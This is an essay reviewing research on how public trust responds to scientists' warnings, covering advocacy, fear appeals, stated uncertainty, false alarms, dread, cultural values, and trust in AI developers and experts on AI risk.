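Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear that people will stop seeing them as neutral. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this fear on 1,235 Americans, a nationally representative sample according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each participant read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. In some posts Wilson only described new evidence or set out the risks and benefits of several policies. In others he called for action in general, for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations, or for more nuclear power stations.

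Only the call for nuclear power lowered Wilson's credibility. One of the researchers reports in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that conservatives trusted Wilson less whether or not he recommended anything, and that readers rated every version as more scientific than political. Wilson was an older white man, the stereotype of a scientist, and a woman might have had less freedom to advocate. The experiment shows that a scientist can ask for a fairly popular policy in a calm tone without losing credibility, but it did not test an openly partisan appeal.

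In a Dutch experiment, described in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 996 people were shown an article by a professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he gave only facts. In the other he also told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found him slightly more credible when he made this appeal, mainly because he seemed to care more. But people who worried little about climate change tended to trust him less when he made it. The appeal also made readers no more likely to feel they should do something about their gardens.

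van Sebille and colleagues also describe research by Shahzeen Attari, whose participants trusted a climate scientist much less on learning that the scientist used a lot of energy at home. If the same applies to AI, executives lose credibility when they warn about a race and keep running in it, as signers of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic complained.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *TIME* op-ed is roughly the AI equivalent of Dave Wilson's post about nuclear power. Most Americans supported a six-month pause at the time, so asking for restraint was not in itself unpopular. Critics focused on Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres. Nobody measured whether readers trusted him less for it, but the experiments suggest that speakers risk more by proposing a controversial remedy than by advocacy in general.

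### Fear, with and without a remedy

Harold Urey told the readers of *Collier's* in 1946 that he was writing to frighten them. A message that tries to persuade by describing a threat is called a fear appeal, and campaigners have argued for decades about whether it works or makes people stop listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups totalling 27,372 people. On average, a more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of the people who saw that message would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

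The effect of a frightening message was 0.43 when it assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not. Even without that assurance, frightening messages did not backfire on average. In 21 comparisons, very frightening messages were on average about as effective as moderately frightening ones.

The figures of 0.43 and 0.21 come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, therefore also looked at 19 comparisons in which researchers had added or removed the assurance themselves. The assurance made a large difference, mainly because people were told that the remedy works. Telling them that they were capable of carrying it out added little.

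Warnings about technology often give readers less to act on than most of these messages did. Four-fifths of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín collected concerned health, where the reader can stop smoking or get a vaccine. The effect in the 11 comparisons on environmental messages was only 0.06. The proposed remedy for the atomic bomb was a treaty, which ordinary readers could do little to bring about, so they could believe the scientists about the danger and still do nothing. Warnings about spray cans were much closer to the health messages, because shoppers could stop buying the cans.

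### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists often leave out the uncertainty in a number because they expect to lose trust by admitting it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that the loss depends on how the uncertainty is expressed. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in Britain. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average trust across all three subjects, on a scale from 1 to 7.

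| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range rightly made people see the number as less certain, but any loss of trust was too small to distinguish from chance. The vague caveat lowered trust in the number, though in a second experiment it did not clearly lower trust in the writers. People who read the caveat may have imagined a much wider range than the true one, or suspected that the writers were hiding the true one.

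Most warnings are predictions rather than facts about the present, such as unemployment. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of claim with COVID-19 figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first repeated the experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, who read that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Another 2,309 people in Britain read about either current deaths or a projection of future deaths, and adding a range again had little effect on trust in either case. However, an earlier American experiment found that giving predicted deaths as a range reduced trust in scientists.

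This evidence suggests that Sagan should have given *Parade*'s readers the two temperatures he gave readers of *Foreign Affairs* to compare. Ordinary readers could have understood them just as well, but *Parade* carried only a vague caveat of the kind that lowers trust.

Nobody argued back in these experiments. In a public dispute, a manufacturer that wants to delay a rule can quote the bottom of a scientist's range and ignore the top, as opponents of CFC regulation could have done with the National Academy of Sciences' wide range for ozone loss. For some warnings, there are no measurements from which to calculate a range. When an AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at more than 10 percent, the number makes a personal judgement clearer without adding evidence for it.

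### After a false alarm

The best evidence on how people respond to failed predictions comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and record what follows. In the years researchers have studied most, about three-quarters of the warnings were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in places with higher and lower rates of false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people. The most likely explanation is that residents had stopped taking shelter.

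In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed people who had been under a tornado warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate or to whether they took protective action. The reason may therefore not be that people consciously lose faith in the forecaster. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm, and some considered a warning correct if there was a tornado in the next town.

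LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a game to test whether false alarms make people less likely to follow warnings. Players decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. They followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but a small change in the number of false alarms made little difference. Giving players the probability of frost helped more, perhaps because those who had seen a 30 percent chance of frost did not feel deceived when the night was mild.

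People who warn about technology seldom issue enough warnings for anyone to calculate such a record, so one conspicuous failure can matter a lot. Critics still cite Sagan's failed forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires against the theory of nuclear winter. A failure can also discredit other people's warnings. Norbert Wiener's failed forecast of mass unemployment made later worries about automation look foolish to economists, even when those worries rested on different arguments. A warning that gives a date but no probability, as Wiener's did, is especially vulnerable to such a failure, although the date also lets people test it.

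### Dread and unfamiliarity

Some dangers frighten people far more than their death tolls suggest. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The specialists' rankings followed annual deaths quite closely, and nuclear power had killed very few people.

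The lay groups' judgments reflected more than ignorance of the statistics. When Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, the answers fell into two main groups. The first, which he called dread, covers dangers that people cannot control, that could kill many at once, or that fall on people who get none of the benefit. The second covers dangers that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strongly people wanted the government to regulate it.

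Slovic's findings help explain why Edward Teller and Albert Latter had so little success in the 1950s when they compared the risk of dying from fallout with the risk of dying from being an ounce overweight. People choose what they eat, but parents had not chosen to have strontium-90 in their children's milk. Fallout was also invisible, came from a weapon people already feared, and might cause cancer decades later. A scientist who wants to reassure the public has to address those differences, even when the probabilities are the same.

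AI only partly fits this pattern. More than a billion people use it, most of them by choice, so it is familiar. But the gravest warnings are about systems that are unfamiliar because nobody has built them yet. This may be one reason why people can say in a poll that AI threatens humanity and still use chatbots.

### The reader's values

Few Americans had heard of nanotechnology in the early 2000s, but most of those who had heard of it supported it. Some researchers concluded that the rest would like it too once they learned more. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (Kahan and colleagues, 2009) tested this on about 1,850 Americans. Some read a short, balanced account of the possible benefits and risks, and others read almost nothing.

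The researchers had also asked everyone about their values, and they compared people who favour free markets and respect traditional authority with people who favour equality and collective action. Among those who had read almost nothing about nanotechnology, the two groups had much the same opinion of it. Among those who had read the balanced account, nearly nine in ten of the first group thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with fewer than one in four of the second. Each group had apparently noticed the half of the text that suited its general view of industry. The earlier polls had been misleading because people who choose to read about a new technology tend to like technology already.

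People's values also affect whom they see as an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed people descriptions of fictional professors with excellent credentials, varying only the position each took on climate change, nuclear waste or gun laws. People were much more likely to call a professor a trustworthy expert if the professor's position fitted their values. A warner's credentials therefore help least in persuading readers whose values conflict with the warning.

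American opinion on AI now shows a similar split between liberals and conservatives. But Democrats had more confidence in AI than Republicans until Donald Trump returned to office and began promoting it, so values alone did not decide which side would worry. People seem to rely a good deal on which politicians support a technology when deciding whether to fear it. The organisers of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence may have had this in mind when they recruited both Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

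### Whom people trust about AI

Researchers have measured trust in the people who build AI much more often than trust in the people who warn about it, though these are sometimes the same people. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025, *PNAS Nexus*) found that Americans thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted that AI scientists were careful about unintended consequences. Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about AI scientists than about climate scientists. The public's low opinion of AI scientists may help an AI researcher who issues a warning, because the warning confirms what people already suspect, but it also makes reassurance harder to believe.

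Trust in a developer has at least two parts. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked people whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, and separately whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. Someone might answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Coxon described his colleagues at Anthropic in a similar way, as people who understood the danger and were building the technology anyway. The survey averaged the answers to both questions with those to a general question about trust in companies, which hides the difference.

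In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, a large majority had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a majority of about the same size was concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Several of those leaders had been saying for years that it could. Many people must therefore share the leaders' stated fear without trusting them, either because they heard it from someone else or because they believe executives only when the news is bad.

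Readers who stop relying on individual speakers may look for agreement among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 specialists could each name the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8 percent. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5 percent, so the experts agreed to some extent, but nearly three-quarters did not name even the most common choice. Concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities followed closely.

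The experts disagreed about which risks matter most, and someone who left cyberattacks out may still consider them serious. But because of this disagreement, a newspaper reader who listens to the experts still won't know which AI warning to take most seriously. The experts may also have used cues themselves. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among everyone's concerns but twentieth for severity, which only people with expertise in a risk had rated. The researchers suggest that experts may have judged risks outside their own field partly by how prominent those risks were.

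### When a cue is evidence

A cue is evidence that a warning is true only if it accompanies true warnings more often than false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 true warnings and 100 false ones, and that the speaker gave up money to speak out in 30 of the true cases and 20 of the false ones. A reader who knows only that the speaker made this sacrifice should raise their estimate that the warning is true from 50 percent to 60 percent (30 in 50). Now suppose that an independent laboratory confirmed the main step of the argument in 60 of the true cases and 10 of the false ones. A warning with that support has about an 86 percent chance of being true (60 in 70). A speaker's sacrifice may therefore deserve less weight than an independent measurement, even if readers find the sacrifice more moving.

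Most of the cues in the experiments are weak evidence by this standard. A writer can frighten readers or name a remedy whatever the facts are. A sincere writer isn't lying but can still be wrong, and Paul Brodeur seems to have believed what he wrote about power lines as firmly as what he wrote about asbestos. Expertise is stronger evidence, provided that it covers the claim in question. The atomic scientists' expertise covered the bomb but not Soviet politics.

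Dread can be a good reason to treat equally likely harms differently, even though it doesn't show how likely a harm is. Slovic argued that lay people's judgements contain legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether anyone consulted the people at risk. For example, a town may reasonably accept the danger from its own cars but refuse a smaller danger from somebody else's laboratory.

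A statement against the speaker's own interest is much stronger evidence when the speaker has also checked the claim. Teller wanted to keep nuclear weapons and understood the physics, so his admission that smoke could cool the climate was stronger evidence than another endorsement from a disarmament group. Roy Curtiss is an even better example. He contradicted his own earlier warnings when he concluded that most gene-splicing experiments were not dangerous, and readers who could not follow the microbiology could still see that he had tested the bacteria before he changed his mind.
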